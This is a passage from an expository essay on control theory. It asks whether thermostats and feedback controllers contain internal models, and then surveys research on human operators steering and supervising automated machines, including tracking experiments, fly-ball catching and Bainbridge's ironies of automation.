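He applies the idea to a home thermostat and finds that it contains a "very compressed model", because its design reflects, for example, the fact that heating raises the temperature. By the same reasoning, a heavy coat contains a model of winter. But a simple on/off thermostat does not satisfy the internal model principle, a stricter theorem about controllers that remove certain errors completely.

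### Why a thermostat contradicts none of these theorems

A thermostat fits the weaker definitions of a model and fails to meet the conditions of the theorems that use stronger ones.

| Result | What the regulator must do | What counts as a model | How a thermostat fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Minimise the entropy of the outcome without needless randomness | A fixed response to each state | It can respond consistently without predicting anything |
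| Wentworth's larger repair | Perform many tasks perfectly from a minimal memory, learning the task later | A memory equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states | It has one task, which it receives in advance |
| Richens and colleagues | Achieve a wide range of goals with several steps | Choices that reveal the transition probabilities | It can't accept such goals |
| Ruffini | Make the record of readings simpler | Any information shared with the world | Its design reflects the fact that heaters warm rooms |

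Turning the dial gives the thermostat a different goal, but each of these goals has only one step, which is to reach a certain reading. The main theorem by Richens and colleagues sets no useful limit on the error for such goals, which have depth 1. A thermostat also cannot be set to choose between a 60% chance of heating the bedroom tonight and a 70% chance of heating the kitchen tomorrow.

Adapting to change is a harder case, because feedback is good at it. Richens and colleagues describe a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a model of causes and effects. The heated room's controller adapts without a model, but only to changes after which its corrections still push the temperature in the right direction and arrive soon enough, a much narrower range than the theorem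 requires.

An outside observer may still be able to describe a thermostat as if it had beliefs about the room, and *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) develops this possibility into a theorem of its own. But none of the results in the table implies that a thermostat must contain anything that could predict the room's temperature.

Regulating a single quantity more precisely doesn't bring a controller closer to needing a model in the sense used by Wentworth or by Richens and colleagues. A thermostat that held a room within a hundredth of a degree of its setting would still have only one task. A less precise controller might need far more information if it had to decide each evening whether to heat the house overnight, wait for cheaper electricity in the morning, or call an engineer because the boiler might not light.

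## Does a working feedback controller contain a hidden model?

None of the theorems in the previous section requires a thermostat to contain anything that could predict a room's temperature. Many people still feel that a device that copes so well with its surroundings must contain some knowledge of them, which they call an implicit model, even if nobody can point to it. Part of the dispute is about what "model" means. But the internal model principle, a result in control theory, identifies a definite structure inside some very common controllers.

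### The argument under Kennaway's essay

When Kennaway published *Without models* in 2009, several readers replied that a thermostat does have a model. One proposed that a controller has a model of its environment if the two share mutual information. By that test, a thermostat has a model because its sensor shows roughly how warm the room is.

Kennaway answered that a thermometer passes the same test but controls nothing. A thermostat works because it follows a rule, turning the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and nothing in the room corresponds to that rule. He also searched his readers' earlier writing and found that they nearly always used "model" for something similar enough in structure to another thing to help predict it. He thought they widened the definition only when they met a device that worked without a model.

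A reader who knew the mathematics of optimal control gave a stronger argument for implicit models. In one standard class of problems, where the system is linear and the noise is normally distributed, a simple linear controller does exactly as well as a program that keeps explicit probabilities for the state of the room and updates them with every reading. Either could take over from the other partway through without losing performance, so it seems arbitrary to say that only one of them has a model.

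The same reader pointed out that working out the implicit model requires assumptions about what the controller is for. Correcting half the measured error is the best policy if the room's temperature and the thermometer's noise have equal variance, whether both are 1 or both are 9. It is also the best policy with a perfect thermometer if the user gives equal weight to the square of the correction and the square of the remaining error. Nobody could tell from the gain alone whether the designer distrusted the thermometer or wanted to save fuel.

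Integral action is a harder case for Kennaway, who said that PID controllers contain no model either. Once the temperature of the heated room has settled, an observer can work out from the running total of the error how much heat the controller has to call for. But the observer couldn't tell from a high total whether the weather was colder or the heater was faulty.

### The internal model principle

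*The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) treated this kind of stored information in general. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states informally that a good controller contains a model of the process that generates the signals it has to track. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) says that, for linear systems, such a model is both necessary and sufficient for removing the error despite disturbances and uncertainty about the system.

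The principle applies only to controllers that remove the error exactly and robustly. "Exactly" means that the error goes to zero and stays there, and "robustly" means that this still happens after the controlled system's properties change somewhat, as long as the loop stays stable.

To see why such a controller needs a model, suppose it receives only the error, and the error has reached zero. The disturbance d is still acting, so the controller must keep producing the output −d/k to cancel it. Since its input is zero, it has to generate this output by itself.

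An integrator can supply steady heat when the error is zero, but a proportional controller can't, because its output is then zero too. Adding a fixed amount of heat wouldn't be robust, since the right amount changes if part of the heater fails. The controller therefore has to be able to generate any constant output.

A disturbance that varies needs a different generator. Suppose a ventilation fan speeds up and slows down once an hour, which changes the room's temperature at a rate that swings between plus and minus 0.05 degrees per minute. The effects of separate disturbances add up in a linear system, so we can leave out the steady heat loss and write

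d = 0.05·sin(ωt)

with ω equal to 2π/60 per minute. Under proportional control with c at 5, the temperature swings by 0.098 degrees either side of its average. Integral action with g at 0.5 reduces this only to 0.080 degrees.

To remove the swing completely, the controller needs an oscillator:

o = c·e + h·w, with dw/dt = e − ω²·v and dv/dt = w

When the error e is zero, v and w behave like the position and speed of a weight on a frictionless spring, and they keep repeating every hour. A nonzero error pushes the weight until the size and timing of its motion are right. With h at 0.5, the swing in the room's temperature is almost gone after an hour and a quarter. If half the heater then fails, the error still returns to zero, because the oscillator can produce a wave of any height. In a room without delays, any positive values of c, h and k work.

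The controller needs no generator for a disturbance that fades by itself, because in a stable loop the disturbance's effect fades too. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) notes that, for systems with several inputs and outputs, its version of the condition may be stronger than necessary if the controller faces disturbances but the set point doesn't change.

### A slightly wrong frequency

If the fan takes 61 minutes per cycle instead of 60, the temperature swings by about 0.003 degrees indefinitely, which is nearly thirty times less than without the oscillator. If the fan takes 66 minutes, the swing is 0.019 degrees. The oscillator slightly increases the swing at some other frequencies. For a disturbance that repeats every 25 minutes, the swing grows from 0.09 to 0.10 degrees.

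The controller therefore tolerates large changes in the room but not in its own copy of the disturbance. *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems* (2017) notes that in more complicated systems, too, the part of the controller with the internal model can vary only in rather specific ways, because the model has to be exact.

Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, think this requirement explains why integral control has succeeded so widely while its generalisations have been less successful. An integrator needs no calibration, whereas other generators have to match the outside world exactly, which they consider unrealistic. A controller can adjust its frequency as it runs, but they say the history of adaptive control shows that this makes it less robust.

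Judging by the heated room example, their complaint seems less serious when a small error is acceptable. Where it is serious, Sepulchre and colleagues propose controlling when events happen, such as when a pendulum passes its lowest point, instead of controlling the whole path of a quantity. They illustrate this with a 1995 experiment in which researchers stimulated the same brain cell 25 times. When the current was constant, the cell's electrical spikes soon came at different times in different trials, but when the current fluctuated identically in every trial, the spikes lined up. Sepulchre and colleagues acknowledge that no theory of event regulation exists yet.

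Bin and colleagues show that, for some kinds of uncertainty, there are problems in which no smooth controller with a finite number of variables can robustly remove all of the error.

### A copy of the disturbance

The oscillator in the heated room copies only the fan. It has the same frequency as the fan, and its state shows where the fan is in its cycle. Nobody could use it to work out how thick the walls are or how much 2 kilowatts would warm the air. The principle therefore doesn't support the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper that a controller must model the system it controls.

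Engineers call the imagined machine that generates the disturbances and set points an "exosystem". *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) describes the internal model as a part of the controller that can reproduce the exosystem's behaviour. An engineer can build this part first and then make the whole loop stable. Stabilising the loop still requires some knowledge of the controlled system, but the engineer doesn't have to build that knowledge into the controller as a model.

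Someone who read the oscillator's state could forecast the fan's next surge, so the oscillator is a model in the ordinary sense. An integrator's state supports only the forecast that the disturbance will stay as it is. Control theorists call the integrator an internal model and Kennaway doesn't, but they agree about what the device contains.

Some living cells also use integral action. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical suddenly rises, the bacterium tumbles less often, but within minutes it returns to its earlier rate, although the chemical is still there. In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues argued that integral feedback explains this. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the cell's receptors, and another removes them from active receptors. In simplified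 form,

dm/dt = R − B·a

where m is the number of tags, a is the receptors' activity, R is the rate at which the first enzyme adds tags, and B measures how fast the second removes them. The number of tags can settle only when a equals R/B, whatever the concentration of the chemical. Changing R or B alters the level to which the activity returns, but the activity still adapts fully to a new concentration.

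The tags thus store a running total of the error, and their number reflects the background concentration. This total is the same constant-disturbance generator as before, and it lets the cell ignore a steady background, but it contains no map of where the chemical comes from.

### The assumptions of the abstract version

Wonham's 2018 version of the principle replaces differential equations with plain sets and functions, which makes its assumptions easier to examine. There are four:

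- Once the system as a whole reaches a good state, it stays among the good states.
- While it is there, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The idea is that the error is zero, so no signal arrives to change the controller's course.
- If two good situations differ, the controller eventually passes through different states in them. This is called detectability.
- The state of the outside world determines the states of the controller and the controlled system.

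The proof is by contradiction. If two different good situations went with the same controller state, then by the second assumption the controller would pass through the same states from then on in both. By the third assumption, however, it must eventually pass through different ones. Each good situation therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's states change in step with the outside world. For example, once the oscillator in the heated room has removed the error, each point in the fan's cycle corresponds to a different point in the oscillator's cycle.

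Detectability partly depends on how an analyst describes the system. If a controller always behaves the same way in two situations, the analyst can satisfy the assumption by counting them as one. For the garden barrel that a running hose keeps full, the analyst would treat all weather as a single situation, which the hose "models" with one unchanging state.

The second assumption excludes most thermostats. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that a controller which uses error feedback to keep a noisy quantity within a margin has to go on reacting while the quantity is inside that margin. The controller never runs independently, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

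Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a simplified version of a system that changes in step with the original. If regulation is perfect and the controller runs independently, the controller is a model of the whole system, including itself. To conclude that it is a model of the outside world alone, they need an assumption like the fourth one, which they find hard to justify.

Their definition allows trivial models. A stopwatch running on a shelf counts as a model of the room and the stopwatch together, even if neither affects the other and its reading gives no information about the room.

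### A spring, a rock and a clock

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that such a permissive definition of "model" can't show that intelligent agents need models. His first counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The outside world is the height of the ground under the front wheel, the controlled system is the frame, and the spring is the controller. A state is good when the ground is level. Thobani supposes that the ground rises in steps, each half the size of the last, until it becomes flat, and that each ground height produces a different spring length. The lengths then correspond to the heights and change according to a fixed rule, so the spring meets the theorem's criteria for an internal model.

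The physics of the spring example is doubtful, since a spring on level ground carries the same weight at any height. But an outdoor thermometer would serve the same purpose, because the length of its column changes with the temperature and would follow a fixed rule if the weather did.

Thobani gives two reasons for denying that the spring is a model. It doesn't use its length to predict anything, and it can't be run offline, because once the bicycle is lifted off the ground, the spring no longer has any information about what lies ahead. The fan oscillator, by contrast, would keep time with the fan for a while even if nothing connected the two.

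A defender of the principle could require the controller to run without outside influence while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock also emits radiation in a pattern that can act as a clock. An analyst can work out from the rock's position and the time on this clock whether the current wave is high or low. The analyst can then group the combinations of position and time that go with high waves, and those that go with low ones, into two states that alternate with the waves, although the sea no longer touches the rock.

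To use the rock as a model, somebody would need to tell which group it was in without looking at the sea. Thobani says this could take an infinitely long list, because the clock never repeats a state. His own example doesn't need such a list, since a person who could count the clock's ticks would only have to check whether the number was odd or even. The objection works better for waves with a complicated pattern, because the decoding rule would have to contain that pattern. The rule would then serve as the model, and the rock would provide little more than a clock.

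As a remedy, he proposes requiring a model to provide usable predictions. Its variables must represent variables in its target, and an agent, either a person or the controller itself, must be able to use that correspondence to succeed at a task. The oscillator meets this standard fairly well, since the match between its cycle and the fan's explains why the room's temperature stays constant. The rock does not meet it, because its correspondence with the waves doesn't explain success at any task.

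### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo and colleagues instead accept that the observer supplies part of the model. Their theorem covers an agent with internal states x and an environment with states y. At each step, the agent's state determines its action, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading moves the agent to its next state. The observer chooses a good set, G, of acceptable pairs (x, y). The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset, R, that the system never leaves once it has entered.

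Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and leaves it unchanged at 20. The system then cycles through four pairs: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20. If the observer accepts temperatures from 19 to 21, these four pairs can serve as R.

The observer can now assign a belief to each state of the thermostat:

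ψ(x) = all y for which (x, y) is in R

The thermostat's "on" state represents the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and its "off" state the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20 and knew the heater was on would expect 20 or 21 next. If the reading was 21, they would rule out 20, and the thermostat would switch to "off", whose belief includes 21. If the reading was 20, they would know the temperature was 20, but the thermostat would stay "on", with the vaguer belief "19 or 20". The definition allows a reasoner to forget information in this way, but not to rule out anything that is still possible.

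The theorem says that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update consistently, are possible in at least one state, and always imply that its goal is met. The proof matches these three conditions to the three requirements on R:

- The system never leaves R if, for every pair (x, y) in R, the next pair (x′, y′) is also in R. By the definition of ψ, this means that every environment state a reasoner would still consider possible belongs to ψ(x′), so the beliefs update consistently.
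- R is non-empty if ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x.
- R lies inside G if every environment state in ψ(x) is acceptable when the agent is in state x.

The theorem assumes discrete steps and no randomness, but it doesn't assume that the agent can observe its whole environment, or that it ever runs independently. It also covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature, though the beliefs are still about the environment.

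This generality lets even a doorstop count as having a model. It keeps a door open and has only one state, so its belief is always the whole of R. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice to begin designing a regulator by building a model, because a regulator can succeed with a trivial model.

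Even in the thermostat's case, the observer supplies most of the model. The beliefs update consistently only when combined with a full description of how the heater changes the room's temperature, and the thermostat doesn't contain that description.

### What an experiment can settle

An engineer can test for a generator without assuming anything about the controller's purpose, by disconnecting the thermometer and feeding the controller a constant reading equal to the set point. A proportional controller turns the heater off. A controller with integral action keeps supplying the heat that the room last needed, and one that also has the hourly oscillator keeps raising and lowering the heat in time with the fan. If the fan's cycle is actually 61 minutes, the heat and the fan will be half a cycle apart after about 30 hours. Everyone who runs this test gets the same result, so whether a controller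 has a generator is a fact about the controller. Which process the generator models also depends on the controller's surroundings, because the same oscillator would match anything else that repeats every hour.

Mutual information depends on where a controller is and on the probabilities specified for different conditions. A thermostat still in its box has no mutual information with the living room where it will later hang. Thobani's criterion is also testable if the controller itself is the user, since an engineer can remove the part in question and see whether regulation gets worse. If the user can be any person, an object can become a model when somebody learns to read it.

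Beliefs depend much more on the observer. Someone who accepts any temperature from 17 to 23 degrees can choose a larger R for the same thermostat. The belief that goes with "heater on" is then that the temperature is anywhere from 17 to 22 degrees, although the device has not changed. Baltieri and colleagues make a similar point about their definition of a model as a mapping that a designer or theorist draws between two systems, not a part inside one of them.

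The thermostat's behaviour rules out some interpretations without establishing a single correct one. For example, an observer can't consistently claim that the thermostat believes the room is at exactly 20 degrees whenever the heater is on, because three steps later the heater will be on at 19. Kennaway, however, was asking what an engineer would find inside the case. His answer still holds for a simple thermostat. In a controller with integral action, the engineer would find one stored number, which some people call a model.

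## How do people control and supervise machines they do not understand?

Researchers cannot look inside a pilot for a stored number, as an engineer can with a controller, so they treat the pilot as a black box and record what the pilot sees and how the pilot's hand moves in response. Aircraft designers wanted these records so they could calculate whether a person could control a new aircraft.

### How people adapt to a machine

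In a standard experiment, an irregular signal pushes a dot around a screen and a person uses a small stick to keep it in the centre. The distance between the dot and the centre is the error. A computer determines how the stick affects the dot, so researchers can give the person a different machine to control without changing anything else.

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) describes how people respond to several such machines, in which a stick controls a dot. When the stick sets the dot's speed, the person's stick movements look like a copy of the error, delayed by about 0.14 seconds, so the person acts as a proportional controller. When the stick sets the dot's position, the movements follow the accumulated error, as in integral action. When the stick sets the dot's acceleration, the person responds mainly to how fast the error is changing, as in derivative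 action.

These adjustments make up for the differences between the machines. In each case, the person and the machine together move the dot back at a speed proportional to the error a moment earlier. This is the crossover model:

Y_p(jω)·Y_c(jω) = ω_c·e^(−jωτ)/(jω)

Y_p and Y_c describe how the person and the machine each change the size and timing of a swing with frequency ω, and j is the square root of −1. The right-hand side describes an integrator with gain ω_c and delay τ. The loop corrects disturbances much slower than the crossover frequency, ω_c, and has little effect on much faster ones.

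If nothing new disturbs the dot, the error obeys

de/dt = −ω_c·e(t − τ)

The same equation describes the heated room with the late thermometer, so the swings die away only if ω_c·τ is below about 1.57.

In one set of experiments, people used a stick to control a dot. When the stick set the dot's speed, the crossover frequency ω_c was about 4.75 radians per second and the effective delay τ was about 0.18 seconds. Their product is 0.86, which gives a phase margin of about 41 degrees. When the stick set the dot's acceleration, ω_c fell to about 3.25 radians per second and τ rose to about 0.33 seconds, so the phase margin was about 29 degrees. Both margins are below the 45 degrees that military aircraft typically need.

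People can't make this adjustment for every machine. Some require the operator to respond to the acceleration of the error, which McRuer and Krendel say is extremely difficult and can't be kept up for long. Their figures come from well-trained, highly motivated men who gave the task their full attention. MathWorks, which sells a software version of the model, warns that the model is valid only near the crossover frequency and doesn't apply to sudden steps.

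Researchers can measure a person's delay by making the machine unstable, so that the dot moves away from the centre. They gradually make the dot move away faster until the person loses control. People with longer delays lose control sooner, so laboratories have used the test to study the effects of alcohol, fatigue, heat and noise.

### When the machine suddenly changes

*Model of Human Operator Response to Step Transitions in Controlled Element Dynamics* (Weir and Phatak, 1967) analyses experiments in which the machine changed without warning. A switch replaced one machine with another only when their outputs were nearly equal, so the dot didn't jump. Some changes reversed the stick's effect, some made it stronger or weaker, and some turned a stick that set position into one that set acceleration.

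At first, operators carried on as if nothing had changed, for about half a second in one run. Next, they moved the stick sharply, often as far as it would go, and reversed it to bring the dot to rest near the centre. They then settled into the small, continuous corrections that suited the new machine. In the five runs with stable types of machine that Weir and Phatak reproduce, the whole process took about three seconds, even when the direction of control had reversed. By contrast, the automatic pilot that Ashby described, with its connections the wrong way round, would never have recovered.

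The operators expected reversals because many of the changes involved one. In two runs where the direction stayed the same, they still first moved the stick the wrong way, then corrected themselves.

Adaptation was slower in other experiments. In a moving simulator, pilots' errors sometimes stayed higher for 20 to 30 seconds after a change. When the new machine was unstable, operators lost control in about half the attempts. But in some experiments with milder changes, people adapted in two or three seconds without noticing the change.

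The sharp movements suggest that operators knew something about the new machine. Suppose the stick sets the dot's acceleration, and the dot is at rest 4 centimetres from the centre. If full stick accelerates the dot at 4 centimetres per second squared, the quickest way to centre it is to push for one second, then pull back for one second. In general, if a is the acceleration at full stick and v is the dot's speed, the operator should reverse the stick when the remaining distance is

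v²/(2a)

If the stick becomes twice as strong but the operator still times the reversal for the old value of a, the dot stops about 1.3 centimetres short. Good timing therefore depends on a value of a that matches the machine, and the operator can use the same value to predict how far the dot will travel before it stops. By the definition used here, an operator who stored this value and used the formula would have a very small model.

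The records don't prove that operators did this. Weir and Phatak treat perfect timing as an ideal that the better runs approached. In one run, the operator replaced the second movement with a series of short, cautious pulses. An operator can stop the dot with such pulses by watching the result of each one, without knowing the value of *a* in advance.

### Running to catch a ball

Many researchers who study how people work with machines assume that skilled operators have an internal model. *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) describes this model as a representation that predicts how a system will respond to a known input. People who hold this view sometimes cite Conant and Ashby's theorem, but the theorem does not address prediction.

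William Powers, whose perceptual control theory was the basis of Kennaway's walking robot, took the opposite position in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He argued that people keep acting to bring what they perceive closer to what they want to perceive, without calculating which action will have the desired result. Much of the debate between the two views has been about how a baseball fielder runs to catch a high ball.

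A fielder with a model of the ball's flight could watch the start of the flight, predict where the ball will land and run there. In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out an alternative that uses the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. This tangent, which is the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, rises at a constant rate if the fielder is going to meet the ball.

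To see why, ignore air resistance and the height of the fielder's eyes. Let T be the time the ball spends in the air, u its horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. After t seconds, the ball's height is ½gt(T − t). If the fielder runs towards the batter at a steady speed w and will meet the ball at time T, the horizontal distance between them is (u + w)(T − t). Dividing one by the other gives

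ratio = gt/(2(u + w))

This increases steadily with t. If the fielder is already standing in the right place, w is zero and the result still holds.

The table shows the ratio for a ball whose horizontal and initial upward speeds are both 20 metres per second. The ball lands about 82 metres away after four seconds. The three fielders stand still throughout.

| Seconds after the hit | 10 metres too close to the batter | At the landing point | 10 metres too far back |
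|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The ratio rises faster and faster if the fielder is too close, and its rise slows down if the fielder is too far back. A fielder can therefore follow a simple feedback rule by running backwards when the rise is speeding up and forwards when it is slowing down. The rule does not use values for gravity, the ball's speed or the wind.

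In *Running to Catch the Ball* (1993), Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes reported that fielders ran at speeds that kept the ratio of the ball's height to its horizontal distance from them rising at a nearly constant rate. The fielders generally reached the landing point at the same time as the ball, whereas someone who had predicted where it would land could have run there and waited.

*How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls* (Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser, 1995) proposes a different rule for balls hit to one side, in which fielders run so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line against the background. Both rules predict similar paths for an ordinary ball, so it is hard to tell from successful catches which one fielders follow.

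In *Catching Fly Balls in Virtual Reality*, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) tested the theories against each other by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players' movements matched Chapman's rule, but not the straight-line rule or the theory that players predict the landing point from a model of the ball's path.

The evidence that people predict a ball's motion is better for the final movement of the hand than for the run to reach the ball. In *Does the Brain Model Newton's Laws?*, Joseph McIntyre and colleagues (2001) studied astronauts catching a ball that moved towards them from above. In orbit, where the ball did not accelerate, the astronauts prepared to catch it too early, as though they still expected gravity to speed it up. A rule that used only the ball's visible position and speed would not have produced this mistake.

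A model might also explain why people use a feedback rule. In *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies* (2016), Boris Belousov and colleagues calculated the best way for a simulated catcher to run. When the catcher had time to keep watching the ball, the best policy resembled the simple rules. When the catcher's reactions were slow relative to the ball's flight time, the best policy relied more on prediction. The calculation used a model of the ball, but a fielder could have learned the resulting rule by practice, and someone who watches only the fielder's path can't tell whether the rule was calculated or learned.

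### Testing what a controller controls

Powers suggested a way to find out what a person or animal is controlling without examining its internal workings. The investigator guesses which quantity is being controlled, disturbs it, and predicts how much it would change without control. If it changes much less than predicted, the investigator looks for an action that opposed the disturbance, then blocks the subject's view of the quantity. If the guess is right, the control should stop.

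Powers demonstrated this with two rubber bands knotted together. The investigator holds one end, and another person, who has secretly decided to keep the knot over a mark on the table, holds the other. If the bands are equally stiff, the knot moves by half the sum of the two hands' movements. Suppose the investigator moves 10 centimetres to the left and the other person moves 9.4 centimetres to the right. The knot then moves only 0.3 centimetres to the left, compared with 5 centimetres if the other person's hand had stayed still.

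The person may be controlling the position of the knot, or may be copying the investigator's movements in mirror image, which would give almost the same result. To find out which, the investigator replaces the band on their own side with one twice as stiff and moves 10 centimetres to the left again. A person who is mirroring moves 10 centimetres to the right and lets the knot slip 3.3 centimetres, while a person who is controlling the knot moves about 20 centimetres and keeps it over the mark. Covering the knot is another check, since it should disrupt control of the knot but not mirroring.

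The virtual-reality experiment on catching used the same idea, disturbing the ball's flight so that the suspected rules predicted different movements by the catcher.

The test can mislead. A heavy table hardly moves when someone leans on it, and a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom, although neither has a controller. To rule out such cases, the investigator must know enough physics to predict what the disturbance would do on its own, and look for an action that opposes it.

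A disturbance may affect two quantities in the same way. During a cold spell, the temperatures in the middle of a heated room and beside its thermostat both stay near the set point, so either could be the controlled quantity. Placing a candle beside the thermostat shows which one is controlled, because only the temperature there returns to the set point.

A compensating controller can pass one test and fail another. For example, a temperature controller that reads only an outdoor thermometer counteracts a change in the weather but not an open window. An investigator should therefore try disturbances with different causes.

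The test can also fail because a disturbance is too strong or changes at the wrong speed. The heated room described earlier, with its two-minute delay, tripled the effect of a disturbance that repeated every nine minutes. An investigator who tried only that disturbance would conclude that nothing was controlling the temperature. People are harder to test because they can change their goal halfway through.

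Even a reliable result shows only what the controller keeps steady, but not how. For example, a person who keeps a knot in rubber bands over a mark might be using a model of how the bands behave or just reacting to the knot's position.

### Steering and watching

Ashby noted that a successful controller removes evidence of a disturbance from the quantity it controls. If a fault develops in an aircraft and the pilot corrects for it, the aircraft's path may show little sign of the fault. The evidence is in the corrections, which the pilot can feel. Someone watching an autopilot make the same corrections may have less evidence of the fault.

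To compare these two situations, Wickens and Kessel had five trainee pilots use a stick to make a cursor follow a moving target, or watch an autopilot do it. The researchers adjusted the autopilot's delay so that it tracked about as well as each trainee. From time to time, the machine changed so that the stick mainly set the cursor's acceleration instead of its speed, and the trainees had to press a trigger when they noticed.

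People responded faster to changes when they were steering than when they were watching, but they missed more of them. With no other task, they reported roughly half of the changes while steering and roughly 70% while watching, with a slightly lower rate of false alarms while steering. Wickens and Kessel concluded that steering was better overall because people responded faster, and they attributed the advantage to what people felt as their hands made corrections.

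They also explained why steering could make a fault harder to notice. If an operator adapts quickly, the error returns to normal and nothing looks wrong. Steering also leaves less attention for spotting faults.

Earlier experiments disagreed about whether people notice changes sooner when they steer a machine or when they watch it being steered. Laurence Young found that people took two to five times as long to notice a change when they watched as when they steered. In a landing simulator, Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry found that pilots were slower to notice a fault in the direction they were steering themselves than in one the autopilot controlled, and that they missed faults only in the direction they were steering. Gawron (2019) reviews these studies in *Is Something Wrong?* and suggests that people notice problems sooner by watching in complex tasks, such as landing an aircraft, and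 by steering in simpler ones.

The experiments also used different faults. In Young's, the machine began responding differently to the stick, so the person steering could feel the change. Ephrath and Curry introduced deviations from the flight path, which a pilot could see on the instruments. Gawron quotes a similar explanation by William Rouse, who thought steering helps if it provides useful clues and leaves the person enough attention to use them.

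### What people learn by steering

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, asked whether experience controlling a system helps people monitor it, and vice versa. They divided 18 people into three groups, described in detail in their earlier paper, *The Internal Model*. One group steered for three days and then watched an autopilot for three days. A second group watched first and then steered, and the third watched throughout.

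This time, the people steering noticed changes both faster and more accurately. The gap between steering and watching was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment, where the same five people had done both. People who had already steered for three days were better at watching than people new to the task. Three days of watching didn't make people better at watching, and it gave those who then steered only a small advantage, which disappeared by the second day.

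Kessel and Wickens concluded that people who steer build an internal model, which they can later use for watching. Their results show that people learn something from steering that they don't learn from watching, although each group had only six people. It is unclear from the results what form this knowledge takes. People might learn to predict the cursor's path, or only which kinds of wobble are unusual.

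The effect of steering is less clear in a realistic cockpit. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 professional pilots, most of them airline captains or first officers, in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot experienced a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on.

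The pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure, whether they were flying by hand or with the autopilot on. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 noticed it from a falling pressure reading on the engine display. They took an average of 70 seconds to notice the ice when flying by hand and 78 seconds with the autopilot on, a difference that was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

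The ice tended to push the nose up without triggering any warning on the displays. Pilots flying manually had to keep pushing the nose down. Two of them apparently did this without thinking and noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, with its wings losing lift because they met the air at too steep an angle.

As the autopilot corrected for the ice, it moved the control column forward. Twelve pilots noticed this movement, and eight noticed nothing until the stall. Pilots who had their hands on the column detected the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than those who didn't. In many newer aircraft, the autopilot doesn't move the pilot's controls, so pilots don't get this clue.

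### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of supervising an automatic controller in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they still leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and to take over when the automatic system fails.

Bainbridge pointed out that the supervisor has to check a machine installed because it did the task better than the supervisor could. She also pointed out that people find it very hard to concentrate for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. An alarm can help, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working.

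Automation also takes away the practice people need for an emergency. An operator who rarely controls a process by hand becomes slower and less accurate. A breakdown usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator who takes over needs more skill than normal, despite having lost some through lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training.

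She also recognised that a feedback controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, until the fault becomes too large to correct. The supervisor then takes over a process that is already far from normal, with little time to find out why. She recommended that the automatic system fail in an obvious way.

In an early experiment described in Gawron's review, pilots missed 5 of 216 autopilot failures in which the aircraft slowly drifted off course, but 39 of 216 in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft. They missed fewer failures when they had a warning light.

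Having other work to do makes supervision harder. In experiments by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people steered a cursor and managed fuel while also looking after a simulated engine. They detected 70% of the engine's faults when they controlled it themselves, but fewer than 40% of the automatic system's failures when it controlled the engine for them. Pilots did better than other people, but still detected fewer than 60% of these failures. People detected fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable.

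### Supervisory control

Supervision also has advantages, and sometimes it is the only practical way to control a machine. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and his colleague William Ferrell studied how people on Earth might operate a robot arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to make the round trip. The operator's own delay of 0.18 seconds brings the total to about 2.8 seconds, so the crossover frequency would have to stay below about 0.56 radians per second, roughly an eighth of what people normally achieve. In Ferrell's experiments, people dealt with delays by making a small movement, waiting to see the result and moving again.

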